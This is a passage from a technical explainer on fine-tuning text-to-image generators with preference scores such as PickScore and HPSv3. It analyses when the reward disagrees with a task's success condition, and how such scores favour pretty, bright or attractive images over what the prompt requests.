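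The same trick did worse than the original prompt on the cat and the narcissus. For the cat, GPT-4 added green eyes, a living room, a patterned rug and sunlight from a window, none of which helps to keep a cat's body from passing through cardboard. So a longer prompt helps when it spells out the thing that keeps going missing, and it can get in the way when it mostly adds scenery. (The drop on the cat task is small enough to be chance.)

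DreamBooth with four pictures beat 50 epochs of PickScore training on two of the four tasks. PickScore training beat both alternatives on the other two, the blue rose and the cat. DreamBooth was sensitive to wording. On the narcissus task, its success rate ranged from 0.43 to 0.96 across the eight combinations of training and generation prompts that Hiranaka and colleagues tried.

In a variation on the PickScore experiment, a developer could generate images with the short prompt but have PickScore score them against the longer one. If PickScore gives more weight to a window when the prompt describes it at length, the reward would favour window views more strongly. This change would require no extra resources or new human labels, and it might have made the mountain run succeed.

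### How to test the window explanation

If the explanation is right, then for the prompt about a train window, PickScore should give a higher score to a mountain view without a window than to the same view with one. This is easy to check by scoring both images.

"The same view" matters here. Two separately generated images would also differ in their light, colours and peaks, and any of those could change the score. A better method is to take images that show the window and use an editing model to paint the frame out, leaving the mountains alone. Editing can leave traces that lower the score, so the test should also go the other way, adding a frame to images that lack one. Let $d$ be the average effect of the window on the score and $a$ the average loss from editing. If editing costs about the same in both directions, subtracting the score without the window from the score with it gives

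$$\text{frame removed: } d + a \qquad\qquad \text{frame added: } d - a$$

and the average of the two results is $d$. A clearly negative $d$ would support the explanation. With $d = -0.5$, for example, PickScore's own formula predicts that only 38% of people would choose the version with the window. If $d$ were close to zero, PickScore would simply be blind to the window, and training would have pushed the model towards something else, such as richer colours, while the success rate drifted. A flat result like the one in the experiment fits this just as well. A positive $d$ would rule the explanation out.

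Even a clearly negative $d$ would not show whether the problem lies in public taste or in PickScore. The researchers could find out by showing people the same pairs along with the prompt. After reading that the picture should be a view from a train window, people might well choose the one with the window. PickScore would then be mispredicting their choice, and a more accurate preference score could fix the problem. If they still chose the open landscape, a more accurate score would be a worse reward for this task.

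A quicker check would cover the whole success condition rather than just the window. Evaluators have already marked each of the base model's 192 mountain images as a success or a failure, and scoring them with PickScore would take seconds. If the successes scored lower on average than the failures, the reward favored failures from the first round.

### PickScore training on newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is old for an image generator. It scores 0.43 on the automatic test GenEval, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the base model in most of the later experiments, scores 0.63. The later experiments use automatic checks instead of human judges and written conditions. GenEval's prompts are also plain requests, such as a photo of four giraffes, and none asks for anything people would rather not see. GenEval results can therefore show whether training with PickScore makes a model more accurate,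 but not what happens when a request is unpopular.

When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, they didn't report the resulting model's GenEval score or text-rendering accuracy (whether it draws a given phrase correctly on a sign). Their other measures all improved. With the KL penalty on, predicted aesthetic quality rose from 5.39 to 5.92 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28 on a varied set of prompts, but these measures overlap with PickScore.

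*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing figures from tests of the models that Liu and colleagues released. One of these models has a PickScore of 23.50, which identifies it as the PickScore-trained model, since Liu and colleagues reported 23.53 for theirs. Its GenEval score was 0.54, down from 0.63 for the base model, but its text-rendering accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68.

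Savani and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, using both Liu and colleagues' method, Flow-GRPO, and their own stepwise version of it, but they got a different result on GenEval. In the table, "binding" means giving each of two objects its own colour. The last row is the model that Liu and colleagues trained directly on GenEval's rules.

| Training | Overall | Counting | Colours | Position | Binding |
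|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| PickScore, Flow-GRPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| PickScore, stepwise | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| GenEval's rules, Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Training on PickScore did no harm in any category here, and it improved counting considerably. This is the best evidence so far that a general preference score can carry information about the number of objects. The success rate for position hardly moved, while training on GenEval's rules raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. PickScore apparently depends little on whether a bench is to the left or the right of a bear.

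GenEval accuracy rose in Savani and colleagues' experiment but fell in the model that Zheng and colleagues tested, most likely because the training prompts differed. Savani and colleagues trained on GenEval-style prompts, so PickScore was comparing images for requests like "three oranges", where a wrong count is hard to miss. Flow-GRPO's standard PickScore training uses prompts from PickScore's own dataset, which mostly name a subject and a style. A model can raise its score on those by making prettier pictures, and only the KL penalty helps preserve its ability to count. The length of training may also matter. The released model was trained for 4,000 rounds, whereas the sample images that Savani and colleagues compare come from steps 60 and 120. Nobody has varied the prompts and the length separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

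If the prompts are the reason, this counts in favour of PickScore for narrow tasks, because a developer with a narrow task would naturally train on prompts for that task. Hiranaka and colleagues did so, with one prompt per run, and saw gains on three of the four tasks.

Savani and colleagues also report a much larger improvement, from 0.28 to 0.60, in models running without classifier-free guidance. Image generators normally use this technique, in which the sampler compares the network's estimates with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, to make images follow the prompt more closely. The base model reaches 0.63 with guidance switched on, so PickScore training mostly made up for the missing guidance. The exception is counting, where the trained model reached 0.67 without guidance, compared with 0.50 for the base model with guidance.

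*dFlowGRPO* (2026) also reports a result without visible harm. It applies similar training to FUDOKI, a generator that builds images from discrete units instead of continuous noise. With no KL penalty, PickScore rose from 20.87 to 23.00, and five other automatic measures, again of quality and general preference, improved too. The paper also describes a steady rise in GenEval accuracy, but does not make clear whether this happened in the PickScore run or in a separate run that used GenEval as the reward.

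Some developers will want accuracy and appeal together, and might add PickScore to a reward that already works. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-OPD*, tried this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by adding one reward after another:

| Rewards in use | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval's rules | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| + text accuracy | 0.89 | 0.91 |
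| + PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| + DeQA (image quality) | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Adding PickScore lowered the GenEval score by 7 points and the text-rendering score by 5. Fang and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting gradients, meaning that parameter changes that raise one reward lower another, and they argue that PickScore's push towards attractive styles overwrites precise geometry. The table is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show that the losses are specific to PickScore. Adding the text reward, a strict rule with no element of taste, also lowered the GenEval score by 5 points, so some of the loss may come from splitting the training between several goals. Savani and colleagues' text-rendering experiment can't separate these effects either, because its reward was 80% text accuracy and only 20% PickScore.

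## When the reward and the success condition disagree

Training with PickScore doubled the success rate for the blue rose but had no measurable effect on the rate for the mountain view, even though the training method was the same. One way to find out why is to compare the rewards of images that pass and images that fail.

Take one prompt and one image generator. For each image $x$ it produces, let $r(x)$ be the reward, and let $S(x)$ be 1 if the image meets the success condition and 0 if it doesn't. A reward-target mismatch exists if the generator can produce a failed image whose reward is at least as high as that of some successful image:

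$$S(x_{\text{fail}}) = 0,\qquad S(x_{\text{pass}}) = 1,\qquad r(x_{\text{fail}}) \ge r(x_{\text{pass}})$$

By this definition almost every general preference score has some mismatch with almost every narrow task, since one gorgeous picture of two blue roses is enough. For training, it matters more how the two groups compare on average:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[r \mid S=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid S=0]$$

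| Case | Gap in mean reward | How it could arise for "one blue rose in a vase" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | $\Delta > 0$ | Most failures lack the vase or the blue, and the score drops for both |
| Indifference | $\Delta = 0$ | Failures differ from successes only in the number of roses, which the score ignores |
| Opposition | $\Delta < 0$ | Most failures are lush bouquets, which people like better |

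All three rows have the same reward and success condition, and differ only in the generator's typical mistakes. A newer model that never omits the vase might make only counting mistakes. A score that was positively correlated with success on the old model's images could then be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with success on the new model's images.

### Which way the success rate moves first

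To predict what training does to the success rate, we need to know how it changes the mix of images. For training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal end point has an exact formula. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a method for limiting reward hacking in image generators, use this result: the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything adds up to 1. With $k = 1/\beta$ (unrelated to the scale factor in PickScore's formula), and $q_0$ for the base model's distribution of images, that gives

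$$q_k(x) = \frac{q_0(x)\, e^{k r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{k r}\big]}$$

At $k = 0$ this is the base model. As $k$ grows, high-reward images take up more and more of the output. Here $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the base model's images, and $\mathbb{E}_k$ will be an average over the reweighted ones. The success rate is

$$p(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0\big[S\, e^{kr}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

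Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{dk} = \mathbb{E}_k[S r] - \mathbb{E}_k[S]\,\mathbb{E}_k[r] = \text{Cov}_k(S, r)$$

which is the covariance of success and reward, a measure of whether they tend to go up together. Because $S$ is only ever 0 or 1, the covariance simplifies. Call the mean reward of successes $m_1$ and that of failures $m_0$. Then $\mathbb{E}[Sr] = p\,m_1$ and $\mathbb{E}[r] = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$, so

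$$\text{Cov}(S, r) = p\,m_1 - p\,\big(p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\big) = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive unless the model always succeeds or always fails, so the sign of $\Delta$ on the base model's images predicts whether the success rate first rises or falls. The factor also affects how fast this happens: for the same $\Delta$, the success rate initially changes about 25 times more slowly if it starts at 1% than if it starts at 50%.

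*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same covariance for any yes-or-no property, and points out that a proxy reward can rise while the true value stalls or falls. The average reward never falls under this reweighting, because its derivative is the variance of $r$, which can't be negative. A rising reward curve during training is therefore no evidence that the reward and the success condition agree.

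Real training only approximates this reweighting, but the sign rule also appears in an analysis of GRPO. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied language models whose answers a faulty checker marks as right or wrong. Their equations predict that the model improves when the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of incorrect ones, and gets worse when it accepts a larger share of incorrect ones. With a reward of 0 or 1, the difference between those two shares is $\Delta$. They then used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python code. Its accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

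### Odds when each group has one reward

The formula is easiest to follow when every successful image gets the same reward $a$ and every failed one gets $b$. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each success by $e^{ka}$ and of each failure by $e^{kb}$, before rescaling. The odds of success therefore change by a simple factor:

$$\frac{p(k)}{1-p(k)} = \frac{p(0)}{1-p(0)}\; e^{k(a-b)}$$

Taking logarithms, the log-odds shift by $k(a-b)$, which is $k$ times the gap.

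For the blue rose, the success rate increased from 0.354 to 0.710. The odds increased from 0.548 to 2.448, a factor of 4.47, so the log-odds increased by about 1.50. For the mountain view, the success rate fell from 0.412 to 0.375. The odds fell from 0.701 to 0.600, a factor of 0.856, so the log-odds fell by about 0.16.

These numbers only illustrate the formula. PickScore doesn't give every successful image the same value, and DDPO can't reweight images one by one, since each update changes parameters that affect all of them. Even if the formula held, we could calculate only the product of $k$ and the gap from the shift. A shift of 1.50 could come from a gap of 1.5 points with $k = 1$ or a gap of 0.3 with $k = 5$. Given the number of images that people judged, the mountain shift could be anything from about −0.56 to +0.25, which is consistent with mild opposition, indifference or mild agreement.

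### Checking a hundred images before training

The gap depends only on the base model's images, so a developer can estimate it before any training:

1. Generate about 100 images for the task's prompt, with the sampler settings that training will use.
2. Mark each one as a success or a failure, without looking at its score.
3. Score all of them with the reward model and subtract the mean score of the failures from that of the successes.

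Hiranaka and colleagues found that their evaluators took about half a second to judge an image good or bad, so even judges who took ten times as long to apply a strict condition would finish the labelling in under ten minutes.

The standard error of the measured gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of successes and failures, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of their scores. Suppose 40 images pass, 60 fail, and both standard deviations are 1.0. The standard error is then 0.20. A measured gap of +0.6 would be about three standard errors above zero, which is good evidence of agreement. A gap of −0.1 would be compatible with anything from −0.5 to +0.3, and the developer would have to label more images or accept not knowing. With these numbers, the true gap has to be nearly 0.6 for the check to have an 80% chance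 of detecting it.

The check is much weaker when successes are rare. With 5 successes and 95 failures, the standard error more than doubles, to 0.46. Careless labelling also weakens the check, because it puts some images in the wrong group. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random and the true success rate is 40%, the measured gap between the groups shrinks by about a fifth.

A developer with several prompts should compute the gap separately for each. Suppose images for an easy prompt average 22 points and succeed 90% of the time, while images for a hard prompt average 20 and succeed 10% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of both gives a gap of 1.6 points between successes and failures, even if the two have the same average score within each prompt. GRPO compares images only within a prompt, so this gap would contribute nothing to training.

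The same labels can give a rough idea of what happens after the first step. Both Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, and Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, whose work covers diffusion models, prove an exact version of the covariance rule that holds for any $k$. In practice it amounts to reweighting the labelled sample:

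$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{\sum_i S_i\, e^{k r_i}}{\sum_i e^{k r_i}}$$

where $i$ runs over the labelled images. The estimate gets unreliable as $k$ grows, because a few top-scoring images come to dominate both sums. In their language-model experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt for a similar estimate to settle, and more when the reweighting was strong. They also found that PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the ideal reweighting did for the same distance from the base model. A hundred labels can thus support a forecast for small $k$, and even that describes ideal training rather than a particular run.

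If the check shows that higher scores tend to go with less success, the score still carries information about success, but with the wrong sign. Sargood and colleagues use a small labelled set to learn how to combine several imperfect scores, and their method can count a high value on one of them against an image. It can't add information that none of the scores contain, so it won't help if no available score depends on the number of roses.

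### A good start and a bad end

The covariance in the derivative is computed over the reweighted images, so it changes as $k$ grows. For example, a base model might produce 40% correct images, which all score 21; 58% plain failures, which score 20; and 2% spectacular failures, which score 23.

| $k$ | Average reward | Success rate | Gap in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.46 | 40% | +0.90 |
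| 0.5 | 20.70 | 50% | +0.60 |
| 1 | 21.11 | 53% | −0.23 |
| 2 | 22.34 | 25% | −1.80 |
| 3 | 22.90 | 5% | −1.99 |

At first, correct images mostly replace plain failures. But the weight of the spectacular failures grows fastest, and once they are common enough, they raise the average reward of failures above that of successes. The success rate peaks at about 53% and then collapses, while the reward rises throughout. The initial check would have shown clear agreement between the reward and the success condition, and a sample of 100 images has a 13% chance of containing no spectacular failures.

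A difference in spread can have the same effect without a separate class of spectacular failures. If the scores of successes and failures each follow a bell curve, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, the log-odds of success shift by

$$k\,\Delta + \frac{k^2}{2}\left(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2\right)$$

Whether the success rate rises or falls depends on the gap between the mean scores of successes and failures when $k$ is small, and on which group has the larger standard deviation when $k$ is large. With a gap of +0.5 and standard deviations of 1.0 for successes and 1.2 for failures, the success rate rises until $k$ is about 1.1, returns to its starting value at about 2.3, and keeps falling after that. So it's worth comparing the standard deviations in the labelled sample as well as the means.

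Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study a related problem in best-of-N selection, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. They prove that choosing from more candidates can lower the success rate only if higher-scoring candidates succeed less often than slightly lower-scoring ones somewhere near the top of the score range. A score can have this fault and still rank candidates well overall, because the top 1% of scores hardly affect an average over all candidates. With 64 candidates, however, about half of the selected candidates come from that top 1%.

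It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In public collections of language-model answers, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all of them in code generation. They didn't test image generators. They also warn against assuming that success will keep rising beyond the number of candidates tested, because no finite sample can rule out a later fall. Training adds a further risk because it can lead the generator to produce images that would practically never appear in samples from the base model.

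The remedy is to repeat the check during training, using images from the current model. The sign rule applies each time, with the current gap in place of the original one. But five rounds of 100 labels already come close to the 512 that Hiranaka and colleagues used for all of HERO's training on a task. Anyone prepared to label that many images might do better to use the labels as the reward.

### How a popular preference could defeat a task

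Hiranaka and colleagues suggested that PickScore failed on the mountain task because people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. For the task's prompt, the base model produces both successes and failures.
2. People who compare those images, on average, like the failures better.
3. The score predicts people's preferences well enough to give the failures a higher mean reward.
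4. Training makes higher-reward images more likely.

If all four hold, the success rate falls, at least at first, even though the raters chose honestly, the score predicted their choices correctly, and the training raised the score.

On the mountain task, the first premise is certain, because some of the base model's images passed and others failed. The gains on the other three tasks make the fourth premise plausible. Nobody has tested the second or the third, and the whole explanation depends on them. The score could mispredict people's preferences by overrating images that pass or by overrating images that fail.

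There is good reason to doubt the second premise, because the users whose choices trained PickScore had written the prompts themselves, and PickScore takes the prompt as an input. Someone who asks for mountains "viewed from a train window" would presumably reject a picture without the window, even if the mountains looked good. People may prefer open landscapes only when they haven't asked for a window. If so, a preference score that takes account of the prompt should agree with the success condition on most tasks whose prompt states the requirement, which is consistent with the blue rose result.

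But a score can take the prompt into account and still give one phrase little weight. Suppose the window adds 0.4 points because it matches the prompt and subtracts 0.6 because it hides part of the view. The objection would then be right that the score responds to the match, but $\Delta$ would still be −0.2. This could happen with the mountain prompt, because an unobstructed panorama satisfies "beautiful mountains" better than a view past a window frame. The balance may also differ between scores. Ban and colleagues describe ImageReward as placing more emphasis on the match between text and image than PickScore does, so the window might count for more with ImageReward as the reward.

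The objection does not hold for conditions that the prompt leaves out, such as the rule against showing the viewer's own train. Rails with a right-angle bend might lower an image's score because they look wrong, but the lower score would reflect general quality.

Rewarding a general preference can therefore make the model fail a narrow task, though by the objection this should be less common when the prompt puts the requirement first. The sign of $\Delta$ determines whether the argument or the objection applies to the mountain view.

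### Other reasons for a low success rate

Three other problems can produce the same disappointing results as a mismatch between the reward and the success condition, and each needs a different remedy.

**Reward hacking** means raising the reward by exploiting its errors. If people really do prefer the open landscape, a score that ranks it first is correct, so there is a mismatch but no hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make a similar distinction in *Correlated Proxies*. They define hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates positively with the true goal on the base model's behaviour, but training on it makes performance on the true goal worse than before. A reward that opposes the goal from the start was never a good proxy, so they don't count its failure as hacking. With success as the true goal, their correlation always has the same sign as $\Delta$. He and colleagues don't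 require a positive correlation, so under their definition an opposed reward can be hacked too.

The spectacular failures in the table above are hard to classify. Laidlaw and colleagues would call this hacking, because the score agrees with the task at first and the success rate later drops below where it began. But if people really do love these images, the score has predicted their taste correctly, and training has only changed how often the generator produces such images. Only new human comparisons of images from the trained model could show whether training exploited an error in the score or followed a real preference that conflicts with the task.

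**Label noise** means random mistakes in the human judgements behind a reward. If people click the wrong image a tenth of the time, an image they prefer 70% of the time wins only 66% of the recorded choices. The noise shrinks the difference in score but doesn't reverse it. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, such noise slows training without changing its final result, as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than an incorrect one.

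If the error rates are known, the rewards can be corrected. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), wrong answers got a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and right answers got 0 in 20%. One correction subtracts 0.1 from every reward and divides by 0.7, which brings the average back to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Language models trained this way did nearly as well as models trained on clean rewards. The same correction wouldn't help with a mismatched reward, because it shifts and rescales the rewards without changing their ranking.

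Averaging over more raters doesn't correct mistakes that all point the same way. Suppose raters in a hurry keep missing a second rose half hidden behind the first. Each oversight is an ordinary labelling mistake, but more raters in the same hurry would miss the same rose. A score trained on their choices would not penalize such images, so for training purposes this is a mismatch between the reward and the success condition. The remedy is to ask raters a more careful question.

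**If the base model never succeeds**, there are no successful images to reward. When $p = 0$, the covariance is zero for any reward, and $\Delta$ is undefined because there are no successes to average. Rad and colleagues find that, under their equations, a model that starts at $p = 0$ stays there.

It's hard to tell a model that never succeeds from one that rarely does. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 images has a 90% chance of producing no successes in a sample of 100. Even a reward that agreed with the task as well as PickScore seemed to on the blue rose, multiplying the odds of success by 4.47, would raise that model's success rate only from 0.1% to about 0.45%. A developer could easily mistake this for a reward that doesn't favor success. To check, the developer can obtain successful images another way, such as with a longer and more explicit prompt, and score them against the original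 prompt alongside the usual failures. If the successes score higher, the reward does favor them, and the problem is that the model produces too few to learn from. This comparison is rough because a longer prompt also changes the lighting and style, which affect the score.

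## Requests that go against majority taste

The train-window result left it unclear whether popular taste opposed the task, but some requests almost certainly do go against popular taste. Most people shown two photographs without a prompt will reject the blurred or badly lit one, but an artist may want exactly that picture. If a general preference score still ranks the pretty image first when the prompt asks for the ugly one, training on that score should make the generator worse at the task.

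### Prompts that ask for blur and gloom

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tuning image generators to one general taste overrides what individual users ask for. To test this, they had Qwen3-VL-235B, a language model that also accepts images, rewrite 300 captions from the COCO dataset. For each caption, they drew two to four of 12 qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion, from VisionReward, a dataset of detailed image ratings. Qwen then added descriptions of what earns a bad rating on those qualities, taken from VisionReward's labelling guide. The rewritten prompts describe things like objects that dissolve into rough smudges, or a flat picture full of noise.

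An image generator then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The second image usually fits the rewritten prompt better, but generators sometimes fail to follow the request. Qwen therefore also judged which image in each pair fitted the rewritten prompt better, and Guo and colleagues dropped the ties. Human raters agreed with Qwen's judgments at a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A preference score passes on a pair if, given the rewritten prompt, it ranks the better-fitting image first.

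| Score | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

BLIP and CLIP only measure how well text and image match, and both did better than every preference score in the table, so the prompts were not too complicated for models of this kind. ImageReward gives the cleanest comparison because it was built from BLIP, and it was 20 points less accurate than BLIP. PickScore's comparison with CLIP is less clean because PickScore started from a larger version of CLIP than the one in the table. HPSv3, the newest of the four preference scores, chose the wrong image more than half the time. When one prompt asked for a badly lit, noisy picture, HPSv3 gave 11.56 to the ordinary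 image and 0.17 to the requested one.

PickScore did much better, with almost the same accuracy as GPT-5-Chat. GPT-5-Chat matched Qwen's verdicts on 85.3% of pairs, although Guo and colleagues counted its ties as votes for the ordinary image.

### Reading the two columns

Accuracy can mislead here because nearly all the pairs have the same correct answer. Guo and colleagues also report F1, a measure that gives no credit for correctly choosing the ordinary image. CLIP-L's accuracy of 0.913 and F1 of 0.954 together imply that it correctly chose the requested image in about 90% of all pairs, so that image must have been the right answer at least that often. A program that always chose it, without looking at either picture, would have beaten PickScore. (BLIP's F1 of 0.972 is too low for its accuracy on pairs this lopsided, and may be a misprint.)

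AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, corrects for this. It is the chance that the score leans more strongly towards the requested image in a random pair where that image is right than in a random pair where the ordinary image is right. If the requested image is right in 95% of pairs, a program that ignores the images and always picks the requested one gets 95% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5, the same as guessing.

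By AUROC, PickScore's choices depend on which image fits the prompt, HPSv2.1's hardly do, and HPSv3's tend toward the wrong image. But AUROC depends heavily on the few pairs in which the ordinary image is right. If there is one pair per caption, there are at most about 30 such pairs, so the difference between PickScore and ImageReward isn't meaningful, and HPSv2.1 can't be distinguished from guessing.

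Accuracy is still informative for training because GRPO compares images made for the same prompt, and accuracy measures how often the requested kind of picture outscores the default pretty one. With HPSv3, the requested picture scored higher in well under half of the pairs. If a generator sometimes produces the gloomy image a prompt asks for and sometimes a pleasant one, this evidence suggests that the pleasant image would usually get the higher reward from HPSv3 and the gloomy image would usually get it from PickScore.

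### Angry faces and blurred photographs

The rewritten prompts change several things at once, so Guo and colleagues also tested emotion on its own. They used Nano Banana, Google's image generator, to make pictures of happy people and then change only the emotion to anger, fear or sadness. They then checked whether each score was higher for the unhappy version than for the happy one when the prompt described the negative emotion.

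| Score | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 ranked the happy face higher about four times in five. Random guessing would do so half the time. The published results don't include PickScore.

A third test used real photographs from AVA, a dataset drawn from photography websites. AVA has labels for techniques such as motion blur and grain, which photographers on those sites mostly use on purpose. Guo and colleagues used language models to help select 2,928 photographs with such techniques, and had GPT-5.4-Mini write two captions for each, one that described the style and one that left it out. An image generator then made a clean picture from the plain caption. HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the clean picture against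 the caption that described the style, and gave the clean picture 5.90 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for imitations of damaged analogue film and about 8 for deliberate blur.

A photograph and a generated image differ in more than style, so part of the 5.90 points may reflect other differences. Guo and colleagues point out that HPSv3's training data included real photographs as examples of high quality, which makes a general bias against photographs unlikely. They also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86, below most modern image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their content was recognisable.

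### Generators trained on general scores

Guo and colleagues gave the same 300 rewritten prompts to ten image generators, including several that other teams had trained on preference scores. One of these, DanceFlux, is the open generator Flux Dev, further trained with *DanceGRPO*'s method on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's image for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its image for the ordinary caption. Its success rate was significantly lower than Flux Dev's.

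The size of the shift shows up when HPSv3 serves as a measure of conventional prettiness, with the plain caption as its prompt:

| Generator | Ordinary caption | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 |

When asked for an ugly picture, DanceFlux made images that were on average prettier by this measure than those Flux Dev made from the ordinary caption.

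The results are more mixed for the PickScore-trained model that Liu and colleagues released with *Flow-GRPO*. Its images for the rewritten prompts were much prettier than the base model's, so it weakened the requested effect. But its success count did not fall significantly (p = 0.57). The test looks only for a fall, using the captions on which just one of the two models succeeded, so a p-value this high means the two models succeeded about equally often. An image counts as a success if it fits the rewritten prompt even slightly better than the same model's ordinary image, so the trained model could succeed about as often even though its images changed less in the requested direction.

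This fits the pair test, in which PickScore mostly ranked the requested image first and HPSv2.1 barely did. But the two generators also differ in base model, training prompts and method, so the choice of score may not explain all of the contrast. The losses are side effects of training on ordinary prompts, which did not include requests for ugly pictures. Training on the rewritten prompts with PickScore as the reward might raise the success rate.

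Guo and colleagues also tested emotions. They wrote 30 neutral prompts with a gap for the emotion, filled in each of four emotions, and used BLIP to score how clearly the resulting faces showed it. The score for anger fell from 0.51 with Flux Dev to 0.27 with DanceFlux, while the score for happiness rose from 0.50 to 0.61. Flux Krea, a related generator that its developers tuned to their own taste instead of a general one, scored 0.65 for anger and 0.60 for happiness.

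### Attractive faces

People can also express a strong preference without noticing it. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity and quality, others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, participants rated each face's attractiveness.

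The analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, because generation quality could not explain a preference between them. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when judging aesthetics (p = 0.0006) and when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may also have influenced the ratings.

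Mannering and colleagues looked for the same tendency in preference scores by using an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 face photographs. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute with PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52), and the fourth strongest with ImageReward (0.30). CLIP without preference training showed no such pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes from the human choices. ImageReward's correlation may be lower because its annotators were told to prioritize fidelity and prompt match over personal taste.

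These correlations come from edits meant to vary one attribute, but the edits may also have changed image quality. On real photographs, HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness labels was 0.35. On images that five generators made from ordinary descriptions of faces, PickScore's correlation with predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.13 to 0.25. Training can amplify a modest correlation like this. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned a small face generator with PickScore as the reward, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1. Predicted attractiveness trended upwards over three epochs in both models, and the faces also became younger and more often female.

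None of those prompts mentioned looks. Mannering and colleagues also tried one that did, "a photo of an unattractive face". They used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise in small steps, following the gradient of a score. The score was HPSv2.1, which takes the prompt as an input and so could in principle have pushed the images towards unattractive faces. The generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, with a predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 20 steps of optimisation raised this to 0.87 while raising the HPSv2.1 score from 0.284 to 0.348.

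This is the clearest example so far of opposition between the score and the request, because the request can be stated in one word and the score rose as the success rate presumably collapsed. It doesn't show that fine-tuning would have the same effect, since gradient steps on a single image's noise can find high scores that a generator under a KL penalty would never reach. Mannering and colleagues also didn't run this test with PickScore.

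They also propose subtracting a multiple of predicted attractiveness from the score. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, this reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction would help with prompts that don't mention looks. For the prompt requesting an unattractive face, it would at best make the score independent of attractiveness, when the task needs a score that rewards unattractiveness.

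### Bright pictures and dim ones

Different preference scores favour different pictures, so they don't represent a single majority taste. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing region of an image. They generated 16 candidates for each prompt and trained the model to favour the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. Judging from example images, they concluded that HPSv2 favours bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while PickScore favours dim, simple ones with muted colours.

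The extended version, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, adds ratings by GPT-4 for two inpainting models:

| Inpainting model | Score used in training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
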